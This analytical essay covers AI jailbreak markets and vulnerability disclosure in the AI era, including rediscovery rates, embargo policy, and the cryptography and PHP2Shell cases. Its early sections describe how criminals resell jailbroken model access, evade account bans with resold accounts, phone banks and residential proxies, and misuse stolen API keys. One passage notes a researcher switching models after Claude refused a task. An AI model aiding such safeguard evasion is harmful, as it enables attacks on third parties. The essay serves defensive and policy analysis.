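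Rapid Response, a method proposed in 2024, trains a filter on a few examples of a new attack so that it can also recognize similar ones. How quickly a developer can block an attack this way depends largely on how soon it finds the first examples. But defenses that keep learning don't seem to be standard yet. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes typical defenses as fixed, while attackers revise their prompts after every failure, and proposes a defense that learns from the attacks it meets.

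### Closing accounts and suing sellers

A developer that hasn't blocked a jailbreak can also stop people from using it by closing their accounts. Google combines filters with protections inside its Gemini models and also disables accounts used maliciously. Anthropic banned the accounts studied in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) and used what it learned from them to update its filters. It now also immediately blocks some requests to its most capable models, including requests for help with ransomware.

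People who lose an account can often get another. Hughes and colleagues found forum users reselling accounts and asking for ways around bans. Since January 2026, forum users have also talked more about banks of mobile phones and connections routed through people's homes, which help them avoid restrictions tied to a device.

Criminals can also use someone else's account. In a case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attackers stole a company's API key, a code that lets software use an AI model, with usage billed to the key's owner. They used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Closing that account would have been a separate step from blocking any jailbreak, which other people could still have used after the account was closed.

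In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over Storm-2139, a network that sold unlocked access to AI services, and the court let it seize a website central to the operation. Two months later, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Members of the network had begun blaming one another, and some suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. The writer of one email claimed that a single service had more than 3,500 users, but had reason to exaggerate a rival's importance. The lawsuit disrupted the sellers but couldn't remove the weaknesses that let people get around the models' safeguards.

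### Paying for something that others give away

Only 14 of the 212 criminal AI services mentioned earlier were for sale when Lin, Liao and colleagues studied them in 2023 (*Malla*, 2024). The others were public projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two websites that host AI applications. The services were advertised as tools for writing malicious code, phishing emails or fraudulent websites. Some used jailbreaks, while others used models with few or no restrictions.

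Prices ranged from a one-time payment of $5 to $199 a month, and some sellers advertised lower prices than their rivals. The best-known service, WormGPT, received $28,325 in cryptocurrency in less than two months. The researchers paid for WormGPT and two other services but never got access, and other buyers made the same complaint. WormGPT's revenue therefore shows that people wanted a criminal chatbot but not that they received one, and its sellers may have defrauded some of them.

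Published jailbreaks also made it harder for sellers to offer anything special. Hughes and colleagues quote people who claimed to have developed a much-publicized service. These people admitted that it was only an unrestricted version of ChatGPT, wrote that anyone could get the same results with a well-known jailbreak, and complained that journalists had failed to mention this. A more recent service, Xanthorox, was advertised as having its own model, but Google found that it relied on jailbroken commercial ones.

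Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the services, and four still worked in March 2024. Three stopped because OpenAI retired the old models they ran on, and two because their websites closed. None of the five stopped because a developer blocked a jailbreak, so a service's lifetime is a poor measure of how long its jailbreak worked.

People had used each public malicious project on FlowGPT an average of 10,603 times, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular projects that weren't malicious. These figures probably include many curious visitors, so they don't measure how many people committed a crime. Lin and colleagues reported the projects to both websites in late 2023. By March 2024, 86% were still available on FlowGPT and 70% on Poe.

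### Forum talk and documented attacks

Hughes and colleagues studied posts about jailbroken AI on forums that anyone could join. They found many requests for free access, speculation about the future of hacking, and excited posts from people who had persuaded a model to discuss something illegal, but no significant evidence that beginners had used the services to build working tools. They concluded that even safeguards people can get around add enough trouble and expense to limit misuse. However, successful criminals may prefer not to share their methods on open forums.

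AI companies have documented real attacks. In Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026, a group it linked to Russian espionage used Claude in attacks on more than 20 organizations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Criminals who extorted companies took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. But these attackers may not have needed a published jailbreak, since much of the work was programming and sorting data. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were unusual, so we can't infer from them what most misuse is like.

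Guru and colleagues studied a larger group of 832 banned accounts. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the six months from March 2025 to 56% in the following six months. They selected accounts with enough detail to analyze, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The ratings measure the risk each attacker posed, not how the attacker got past the safeguards, so the rise isn't evidence that jailbreaks became more common or more effective.

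Anthropic argues that people no longer need to be skilled to carry out sophisticated attacks, whereas Hughes and colleagues found that AI mostly helped people who already had skills. Both could be right about the people they observed. If 1,000 beginners try to use AI for an attack and ten succeed, someone reading forums will mostly see posts from the 990 who failed, while a company's investigators will focus on the ten who succeeded.

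Posts on the forums can also leave out important developments. Hughes and colleagues found no credible accounts there of AI discovering new software flaws. But Google identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit.

Reports from OpenAI and Google differ on how much AI has changed attacks, perhaps because the attacks changed in the seven months between them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. It found that these networks were using AI to speed up old methods, not gaining new kinds of offensive ability. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift toward using AI on an industrial scale.

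Each company mainly sees what happens on its own services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. If two companies each find 40 operations, the total could be from 40 to 80, depending on how many they both found. A company that blocks a jailbreak may also see misuse fall because people have moved to a competitor or an open-weight model.

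### Do developers fix jailbreaks faster than vendors fix software?

Jailbreaks are as easy to copy as exploits. The average one in Shen and colleagues' collection was 555 tokens long, or roughly 400 words. But a user of a hosted model may have to pay for access. Forum users complain that they quickly reach their usage limits, and look for cheap premium accounts.

Many jailbreaks took less skill to use in 2023 than exploits normally do, because people only had to paste in some text, whereas an exploit may need changes before it works on a particular system. This difference may be shrinking as jailbreaks for hosted models become more elaborate. A beginner who gets an answer from a jailbroken model may still be unable to use it. Forum users warn that people who don't understand programming can't find or fix the mistakes in code a model writes for them.

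Developers of hosted models don't have to wait for customers to install a fix, but they don't always use this advantage. OpenAI's June 2023 update left the jailbreaks almost as effective as before. If forum users are right that jailbreaks now last a week or less, developers now block them much faster than most software owners install patches.

A patch usually removes the flaw itself, but a block on a jailbreak may stop only one wording. The altered jailbreaks of 2023 show how much of the weakness can survive a block, while Piet and colleagues' filter shows that a developer can block many new versions without seeing each one first. Neither study tested the leading models of 2026, so we don't know which result better describes them.

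Researchers could measure how long a published jailbreak works by recording when it first appears and testing it daily on the same hosted model until it fails. They could then try altered versions to see how much of the weakness remains. These tests wouldn't show how many people used the jailbreak or whether its answers helped anyone do harm. Developers may be able to learn more from their own records by comparing the date of first use with the date of the block and looking at what the same accounts tried next.

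## Does secrecy still help when AI can find a flaw from a hint?

Secrecy still helps, but often for weeks rather than months. Withholding the details of a software flaw protects users only until someone else finds it. Before AI could search code, two people usually didn't find the same flaw within a few months of each other, so a private report gave the vendor time to write a patch. Now many people can point the same AI model at the same program, and a hint may be enough for it to find the flaw.

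### Estimates from before AI could search

Two studies from 2017 estimated how often secret flaws are rediscovered, with quite different results. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group they call BUSBY to check how often other people had found the same flaws and made them public. This happened to 5.76% of the group's secret flaws in a typical year, 0.87% in a typical 90-day period, and 40% over all 14 years of data.

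In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) compared knowing of a flaw to knowing where treasure is buried, and noted that several people can know this at once. They found that two different parties had reported 12.7% of more than 2,600 serious flaws before the public learned of them. The share was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for the Android operating system, but only 2 of 57 flaws for OpenSSL, an encryption library.

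The studies differ partly because they compared different groups of people. BUSBY's researchers wanted flaws they could turn into working exploits. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such researchers look for different flaws and use different methods than people who report what they find. Herr and colleagues compared people who all reported to the same vendor and often used similar tools. They also counted Google's own automated testing system as a finder if an outsider reported the same flaw.

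Neither study measured how often attackers found a flaw that somebody else was keeping secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that Ablon and Bogart measured how often zero-days become public, which isn't quite what critics of government secrecy worry about. A criminal who found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet would not change the 5.76%. Herr and colleagues also missed people who kept their finds quiet, and anyone who found a flaw after the patch came out and had no reason to report it. Both studies therefore probably underestimate rediscovery.

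### How long does a secret last?

If somebody else has a chance *p* of finding a flaw on any given day, it stays private for *t* days with probability

(1 − *p*)^*t*.

| Daily chance of rediscovery | Still private after 30 days | Still private after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 99% | 98% |
| 0.25% | 93% | 80% |
| 2% | 55% | 16% |

The first rate is close to Ablon and Bogart's yearly figure, which works out at 0.016% a day. The second matches the rate for Android, where 20.2% of flaws had a second finder within three months. The third illustrates what AI might do, since nobody has published a measured rate for 2026.

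The daily chance that someone finds a flaw can rise a hundredfold just because more people are searching, even if none of them gets better at it. If one searcher has a 0.02% chance of finding the flaw each day, 100 independent searchers have a combined chance of about 2%.

However, people who use the same AI model tend to find and miss the same flaws, so an average rediscovery rate can be misleading. If half of all flaws have a 4% daily chance of rediscovery and the other half have none, the average is 2%. After 90 days, 51% of the flaws will still be private, compared with 16% if every flaw had a 2% daily chance. Nearly all of that 51% will be flaws the model can't find.

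Someone who rediscovers a flaw may be harmless. If the chance of rediscovery is 2% a day but only one finder in ten is an attacker, there is an 84% chance that no attacker finds the flaw within 90 days. The other finders can still do damage by accident if they publish without knowing that the vendor is working on a patch.

### The same bug, reported again and again

Open-source maintainers, who look after software that anyone can read and modify, were among the first to complain about duplicate reports. heise's *Linus Torvalds* reports that Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, called flaws found with AI tools "by definition not a secret," because other people can find them the same way. He said that duplicates had made the project's security mailing list almost unmanageable, and that private lists made the problem worse. People outside a private list can't see that someone else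 has already reported the same flaw. Torvalds wanted people reporting flaws to check whether they were already fixed and to send a patch with the report.

Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, raised the same problem on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Coopersmith (2026) replied that other maintainers seemed to agree, and linked to the Linux kernel's documentation on security bugs and a presentation about three programs that look up internet addresses.

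Stanley (2026) was concerned partly about workload, writing that the projects already limited embargoes to 90 days but that their processes were "bursting at the seams." *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes a comment describing a similar problem from the maintainer of rclone, a program for copying files. The project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and then more than 40 in one month, about 75% of which contained something worth looking at. When projects are this overloaded, handling reports privately can slow repairs even if nobody rediscovers the flaws.

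One participant in the oss-security discussion, posting as ROI AI (2026), had reported about a dozen flaws to a major project, and nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. That is some evidence against a very high rate of duplicates. If half of all reports were duplicates, a set of 12 would contain none about once in 4,000 tries. But at the 12.7% rate that Herr and colleagues found, that would happen about one time in five, so this is consistent with a fair amount of rediscovery. The maintainers may also not have checked all the reports yet.

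ROI AI added that duplicate reports can help maintainers decide what to fix first. If three people report the same flaw in a week, attackers could probably find it soon too. Maintainers lose this information if people stop reporting flaws they assume somebody else has found.

### Ten minutes after the fix

A flaw is much easier to find when the searcher knows roughly what to look for. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, saw signs of this in August 2026. Somebody shared a proposed fix for discussion, and within about ten minutes Madhavapeddy's website began to receive probes for the same kind of flaw. Such probes would normally have taken a few days to start, and maintainers had considered it reasonable to release the finished patch within a week or two. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated programs were watching public code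 for changes.

OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, appears to describe the same flaw. Somebody reported it privately on August 11, the proposed fix became public on August 14, and the patched version was released on August 20. If this is the right case, attackers had about six days to use the hint before users could install the patched version.

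The timing alone is weak evidence, because websites receive automated probes constantly and some may have arrived by coincidence. Madhavapeddy's own experiment is stronger evidence. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the finding that Madhavapeddy's AI agents could locate the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about," which would have allowed an attack well before the patch was public. Claude Fable refused the task, so Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. But Madhavapeddy already knew the flaw existed and could recognize the right answer. An attacker following a vague rumor might waste time on false leads.

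Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a flaw, and an AI agent can check each function for $1. An attacker who checks them in random order will spend about $5,000 on average. If a proposed fix reveals that the flaw is in one of the 50 functions that handle files, the average cost drops to about $25.

If checking a function cost a tenth of a cent, the attacker could search the whole program for $10 and wouldn't need the hint. If it cost $1,000, even the narrowed search would cost about $25,000, which might be more than the flaw is worth. Hints therefore help attackers most when a full search is too expensive but a narrowed one isn't.

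One vendor's patch can also be a hint about another vendor's software. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* explains that vendors with the same flaw coordinate their releases because outsiders can study the first patch and learn that the other product is still vulnerable. The 2026 essay argues that people have long broken these embargoes, sometimes because a third party independently found and published the flaw. AI adds to this old problem by making it easier to find the flaw independently and to study the first patch.

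### Are confidential reports still worth anything?

*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) argues that confidentiality matters much less than it did. Valsorda, who formerly led security for the programming language Go, used to tell new team members that researchers who reported flaws privately were doing maintainers a favor. The researchers shared an insight that few people had and gave maintainers time to fix the flaw before attackers learned of it, so maintainers owed them a quick response and credit.

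Valsorda now thinks AI models are as good as almost any security researcher, and that attackers can ask a model instead of waiting for someone to publish a flaw. The hard part is sorting real flaws from false alarms, probably for attackers too. In a footnote, Valsorda concedes that not everyone can use the best models yet, but expects openly available ones to catch up within one to three months.

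Avery Pennarun replied that the situation would probably be temporary, because finding flaws will become hard again once developers have fixed the ones AI can easily find. Valsorda answered that the current conditions would last at least as long as models keep improving. Frederik Braun thought that some reports were still special, and Valsorda agreed that maintainers need a separate process for extremely severe flaws and for reports from highly trusted people. Juho Forsén, who has reported many flaws in Go, wanted maintainers to rely more on their relationships with trusted reporters.

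William Woodruff, who sorts through more than a dozen reports a week, sided more with Valsorda. Many of the reports describe real defects whose effect on a typical user is unclear, and the volume has made Woodruff much less inclined to use coordinated disclosure. Woodruff also finds it easier to ban troublesome reporters, since someone else will probably use AI to send a better report of the same flaw.

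The software company Red Hat still defends embargoes as a temporary head start for defenders, typically shorter than 30 days. Without them, the company says, attackers would be reading the details while users had no patch. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, adds that AI's speed doesn't remove the need for a process based on people and trust.

These positions are partly compatible, since Red Hat could be right about short embargoes and Valsorda about long ones. If a flaw has a 2% chance of being rediscovered each day, it will more often than not stay secret for 30 days, but usually not for 90.

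Keeping a flaw secret can also help after somebody has rediscovered it, because publishing it could still bring in more attackers. Valsorda's argument is strongest if the attackers who would read a report could have found the flaw without it. The probes of Madhavapeddy's website suggest that this isn't yet true of all attackers. If they could easily find every flaw themselves, they would have little reason to watch public code for hints.

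### Thirty days instead of ninety

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) takes a middle position. The company searches other people's software for flaws and had been giving vendors 90 days before publishing them. For flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, it will give vendors 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise.

Anthropic said the old policy assumed that people fix flaws at human speed and seldom find the same flaw independently. It now sees more rediscovery and thinks models can help vendors write patches faster. It gave no rediscovery rate, so outsiders can't check whether 30 days is the right length.

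We can still work out when a shorter deadline would help. The table below assumes a 2% chance of rediscovery each day. It shows for how many days, on average, someone other than the finder and the vendor knows about the flaw before the patch.

| | 90-day deadline | 30-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor finishes on the deadline | 48 days | 7 days |
| Vendor needs 60 days in either case | 25 days | 37 days |

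The shorter deadline removes 41 days of exposure if it makes the vendor work faster, and adds 12 if the vendor can't. Those 12 days understate the harm, because after publication anyone can know of the flaw, not just one or two rediscoverers. At the older rediscovery rate of 0.02% a day, the shorter deadline would have removed less than one day of exposure if the vendor sped up and added about 30 if it couldn't. A 90-day deadline therefore made sense when rediscovery was rare, and a 30-day one can make sense now if most vendors can meet it.

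Anthropic tries to help maintainers meet the deadline. Where possible, its reports include a patch or another way to reduce the danger, and it agrees on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports. It will also negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. If attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline remains seven days. The new deadlines don't cover AI findings that no person has reviewed.

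Anthropic will also share full technical details 30 days after a patch is available, instead of 45. The delay gives users time to install the patch, but it protects them less if attackers can use AI to work out the details from the patch.

### Giving defenders the better model first

Even if defenders can't keep a flaw secret, they might get earlier access than attackers to the AI model that can find it. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt and colleagues consider an AI company that can release a new model to everyone at once, give it to defenders first, or withhold it from everyone. The company tries to reduce the damage from attacks but loses money for each week it delays a general release.

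The weekly success rates that Landolt and colleagues assume for Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Claude Mythos Preview imply the following average times.

| Who has the newer model? | Attacker's exploit is ready | Vendor's patch ships |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the vendor | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If both sides get the newer model, the vendor saves three weeks, but the attacker saves more than four and a half weeks. A better model also doesn't make users install the patch faster. If only the vendor has the newer model, the patch ships a week and a half before the attacker is ready.

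The full calculation, which also accounts for attackers working backward from patches, gives a similar result. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, but defenders' losses barely changed, going from 13.79 to 13.22. A loss of 1 is roughly the damage from a week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. When defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers had only Opus 4.6, losses fell to 9.47. Moving to Mythos Preview therefore helped defenders much more when attackers had a weaker model.

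Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks if two flaws were open at once and 12 weeks if only one was. These lengths depend on the assumed penalty for delay, which they chose from the range where the best head start is neither zero nor as long as possible. The case for some head start is less sensitive to the assumptions. When they varied the estimated success rates, giving some head start was the best policy in 80% to 95% of runs for each new model.

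Some of the assumptions should make the results conservative. For example, the defender in the model can see how far the attacker has got, which a real defender usually can't. But the model also assumes that attackers can't get an equally good AI elsewhere. If open models catch up within three months, as Valsorda expects, a 24-week head start would last only about half that long.

The model also has a single defender, who gets the new AI immediately. In practice, an AI company has to choose which defenders to include. Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, but not all smaller projects had the same access. A reader's comment on Schneier's post quotes Madhavapeddy asking Project Glasswing to include the OCaml team. If attackers get the newer AI while a small project still relies on the older one, the exploit would arrive six weeks before the patch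 at the rates above.

Early access temporarily makes the ability to find flaws a club good. Restricting access may be easier than keeping each flaw secret, because a company that runs a model on its own servers controls who can use it. But an attacker who gets into one partner's account could use the model to search for many flaws, whereas a leaked report usually reveals only one.

### Announcing a weakness without naming it

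Anthropic and OpenAI faced a harder disclosure decision when researchers testing unreleased models separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies announced the findings on December 5 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), without naming any algorithms. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

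Anthropic had been more open a few months earlier. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named the two targets of its new attacks: HAWK, a method for digital signatures, and a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. The attacks didn't affect any system in use, so naming the targets put nobody at risk.

The December announcement still helps a searcher by revealing that the weaknesses exist, that AI can find them, and that they are in the mathematics rather than in faulty code. The searcher can also rule out the *post-quantum* standards of the US standards agency NIST, which use different mathematics meant to withstand quantum computers.

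Just knowing that a weakness exists can make it worth searching for. Suppose attackers are considering ten algorithms, each with an independent 1% chance of having a weakness that a $1 million search would reveal. If a weakness is worth $50 million to them, a search returns $500,000 on average, which is less than it costs, so they won't try. Once they learn that at least one of the ten has such a weakness, the chance for each rises to about 10%, and the average return rises to more than $5 million. Naming the algorithm would make success certain and save them from searching the others.

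Clive Robinson, a reader of Schneier's blog, had foreseen this problem in September. He argued that a government's embargo notice would have to be almost meaningless to avoid giving AI agents a useful hint, and that even a change in the developers' behavior could tip off attackers who were watching.

However, an attacker also needs an AI that can find the weakness, and the two labs used models they hadn't released. Both labs succeeded, which suggests that more than one organization can do this work, although they may not have found the same weaknesses. They acknowledged in the statement that "American labs are not the only research labs."

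Withholding the details hurts defenders less here than it would with most software flaws, because they can protect themselves by switching to the post-quantum standards without knowing which older algorithm is weak. Telling everybody to switch also doesn't show attackers where the flaw is, while a software patch often does.

Defenders need to know how urgent the switch is, and the official messages differed. On December 2, the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat," but in a notice issued with two other federal bodies, it reported no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Bitcoin owners can't tell from the labs' statement whether the discoveries affect the elliptic-curve mathematics that protects their coins. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI,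 Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, took the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe is imminent, but outside cryptographers can't test that conclusion without the details.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the labs quote in their statement, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. A pause by the labs that found the weaknesses wouldn't stop others from searching, and could leave defenders with less warning.

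Secrecy will have to last much longer in this case than for a typical software flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to switch their own systems and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Many other organizations will probably take longer. If others have a 0.02% chance of finding the weaknesses on any given day, there is a 96% chance that the weaknesses will still be private at the end of June 2027. If the daily chance is 2%, the chance that they will still be private then falls to 1.5%.

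## What should be published, to whom and when?

Someone who finds a flaw should usually first tell whoever can fix it, then warn users once they can do something about it, and publish working attack code last, if at all. This order can change if attackers already know of the flaw, if nobody will fix it, or if publication would protect people much sooner.

### Minefields and open-source software

In a 2004 paper, the legal scholar Peter Swire asked why armies keep their defenses secret while many programmers publish their code. His answer, as Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, was that disclosure can help both attackers and defenders, in proportions that vary from case to case. An army that reveals where its land mines are helps the enemy and learns little from outsiders. Software flaws, by contrast, are hard to hide, and programmers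 who learn of one can fix it.

We can turn this into a rough rule. Suppose *n* attackers know of a flaw, each does the same harm every day, and the flaw stays open for *T* days. Publication adds *m* attackers but shortens the time to *T*′ days. It reduces the total harm if

*T*′/*T* < *n*/(*n* + *m*).

The time a flaw stays open must shrink by a larger factor than the number of attackers grows. If publication raises the number of attackers from 10 to 50, a flaw that would have stayed open for 90 days must close in less than 18.

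The rule assumes that attackers don't compete. If the first ten attackers would have emptied the pool within 90 days anyway, publication can't increase the total stolen, and it reduces it if a fix arrives before the money runs out. The rule also treats all attackers alike, so it can't be used when one newcomer might do more harm than all the others together.

### Who gains from reading about a flaw?

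Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge without publication, by finding it themselves or hearing it from one another. They reject the common excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same thing, because everyone in a field could use it. They want researchers to ask what decision the whole field should make. That is a good basis for a professional norm, but a researcher who knows that someone else is about to publish can't prevent much harm by keeping quiet.

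Attackers must also be able to use what they read, so publication most helps those who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone."

Suppose 1,000 people want to exploit a flaw. Fifty can find it alone, another 250 can build an attack from a written description, and the other 700 need a finished tool. Publishing a description raises the number of capable attackers from 50 to 300, and publishing a tool raises it to 1,000.

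Now suppose an AI model lets 200 of the 250 find the flaw themselves, and lets 300 of the 700 work from a description. Publishing the description now raises the number of attackers who can exploit the flaw from 250 to 600. That adds 350 attackers instead of 250, but multiplies the total by 2.4 instead of six. By the rule above, publication used to be justified only if it led to the flaw being closed in less than a sixth of the time. Now the limit is five-twelfths. Better AI can therefore strengthen the case for publication even when more people misuse the description.

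According to Shevlane and Dafoe, defenders gain little from a warning about a danger they already know about, or from details they can't use. For publication to help them, a fix must also exist and be cheap enough to be widely adopted. Political scientists Shapiro and Siegel similarly concluded that the case for governments publishing weaknesses in nuclear power plants depends on whether terrorists already know of them and whether publication would lead to repairs.

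### Do the rules for software suit AI?

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, software is unusually well suited to disclosure because vendors can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet. Other fields have no equivalent of a patch. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use. The only complete remedy was to replace the systems, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker against a nuclear attack.

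Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a dispute about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of the staged release borrowed arguments from software security. Two students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that attackers could easily build one too, and one of them noted that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

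Delaying publication by a month is useful in software because a vendor can write a patch in that time. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are much harder to change than software. For example, criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People could protect themselves by no longer trusting familiar voices, but that trust is useful. Programs that detect AI-generated material help only partly, because attackers can train their own systems to avoid detection.

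Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the other benefits of science, which might still justify publication. They were also discussing AI research in general, not jailbreaks. A jailbreak of a hosted model is more like a flaw in a website, because the developer can block it centrally. A jailbreak of an open-weight model is more like the weakness in the master keys. Some software flaws also lack the easy remedy that Shevlane and Dafoe describe, as the firmware study found for routers and cameras.

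Secrecy also relieves vendors of pressure to fix flaws. In October 2026, maintainers patched two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose language is known. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of maintainers had known of the problem long before the public did. A publication deadline might have produced a patch sooner, although the team may have lacked time rather than motivation.

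Outsiders also need information to check what companies say. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that openness helps people hold AI labs to account. For example, Anthropic judged that the jailbreak reported by Amazon gave attackers almost nothing new, and independent researchers would have needed the details to test that judgment. But they could have received them privately, so the need for outside checks supports giving outsiders access and only sometimes supports publication.

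### How much should a finder reveal?

A finder can release information in stages, and each stage helps different people.

| What the finder releases | How it helps defenders | How it helps attackers |
|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | They can get staff ready or disconnect systems | They know that a search may succeed |
| Its class | They can look for similar mistakes in their own code | They can search for one kind of mistake |
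| Its severity and the versions affected | They can decide what to patch first | They can choose a valuable target and skip irrelevant code |
| Full details | They can write and check patches and detection rules | Skilled attackers can build an exploit |
| Working code | They can test whether their systems are exposed | Less skilled attackers can use it too |

The PHP flaws known together as PHP2Shell show how much the early stages can reveal. Poireault (2026) reports in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that a forum user posted the identifiers on October 20 and claimed that the flaws were of maximum severity and affected versions as far back as PHP 5. The user later said they hadn't known of any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

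The post helped defenders. European and British security agencies told organizations to prepare for immediate patching, and the European agency suggested isolating systems that couldn't be patched quickly. Many websites went offline as a precaution, Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*. But attackers can also use a list of affected versions to estimate how old the faulty code is. If only a fifth of a program is that old, they can skip the rest.

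One company found a flaw with even less information. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) summarizes an account by Dan Lorenc, the head of Chainguard, which supplies secured open-source software. On October 16, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night, the company found the same problem using its own tools and an AI model with a basic prompt. Chainguard had expertise and a tip from someone it could trust, so someone who had only read a rumor might have done worse. Even so, announcing that a flaw exists is worth the risk mainly if defenders can act on the news.

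Shevlane and Dafoe note that written results often prompt other people to produce tools that are easier to use. A finder who publishes full details but no code may therefore delay working code only briefly. That delay helps mainly when users are installing a patch in the meantime.

### Telling some defenders first

A finder can share the details with only vetted defenders, rather than publishing them or keeping them secret. This lets the finder exclude everyone else from the knowledge for a time, as security companies exclude non-clients from the club goods they sell.

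Nearly 100 vendors were eventually observing an embargo on two flaws in PHP, according to Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation. The security firm Calif found one of the flaws in August using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, another company, Wiz, independently found both, and the response took two months.

Chainguard released fixed versions at 07:41 UTC on October 21, about six hours before the planned release. Lorenc said it released early because the flaw was easy to find, much about it was already public, and other security companies had confirmed attacks. Adermann replied that those companies had only seen people probing and trying to exploit the flaws, and had not confirmed that anyone succeeded. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17 and reports mass activity soon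 after the patches came out. These accounts are compatible if the early attempts failed.

Barnes thinks Chainguard was wrong, because other vendors had held back their fixes so that no vendor's head start would leave another's users exposed. Chainguard made its fixed versions available to everyone, but most PHP users get their software from other distributors. Some of those distributors were still preparing their own versions, and attackers could study Chainguard's fix in the meantime.

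An embargo with more members protects more people if it holds, but is more likely to leak. Suppose ten hosting companies run 60% of a million websites, and 100 companies run 90%. A company that hears early can protect its sites as soon as the patch comes out, while attackers compromise 20% of the sites run by everyone else. If anyone leaks the details before the patch is ready, attackers compromise 20% of all sites. The table shows how many sites attackers can expect to compromise.

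| Chance that each company leaks | Tell 10 companies | Tell 100 companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91,000 | 134,000 |
| 0.1% | 81,000 | 37,000 |

Telling the larger group of 100 companies more than halves the damage if they are careful, but increases it if they are careless, because there is then a 63% chance that at least one will leak. Telling most of them only shortly before release also lowers the risk, since each has less time to leak.

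Selective sharing also tends to favor large firms, because they protect more people and are more likely to have staff who can handle secret reports. A small hosting company may hear later, although its customers are in just as much danger. Early knowledge can also help a security company's business by letting it advertise protection on the first day.

Access doesn't guarantee a quick repair, however. A ProPublica story republished by Techdirt describes Microsoft's early use of Claude Mythos Preview, which found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint in April 2026 alone. In May, a manager said the model was finding flaws faster than the company could patch them. A vendor with this kind of backlog may benefit more from help testing patches than from another list of flaws.

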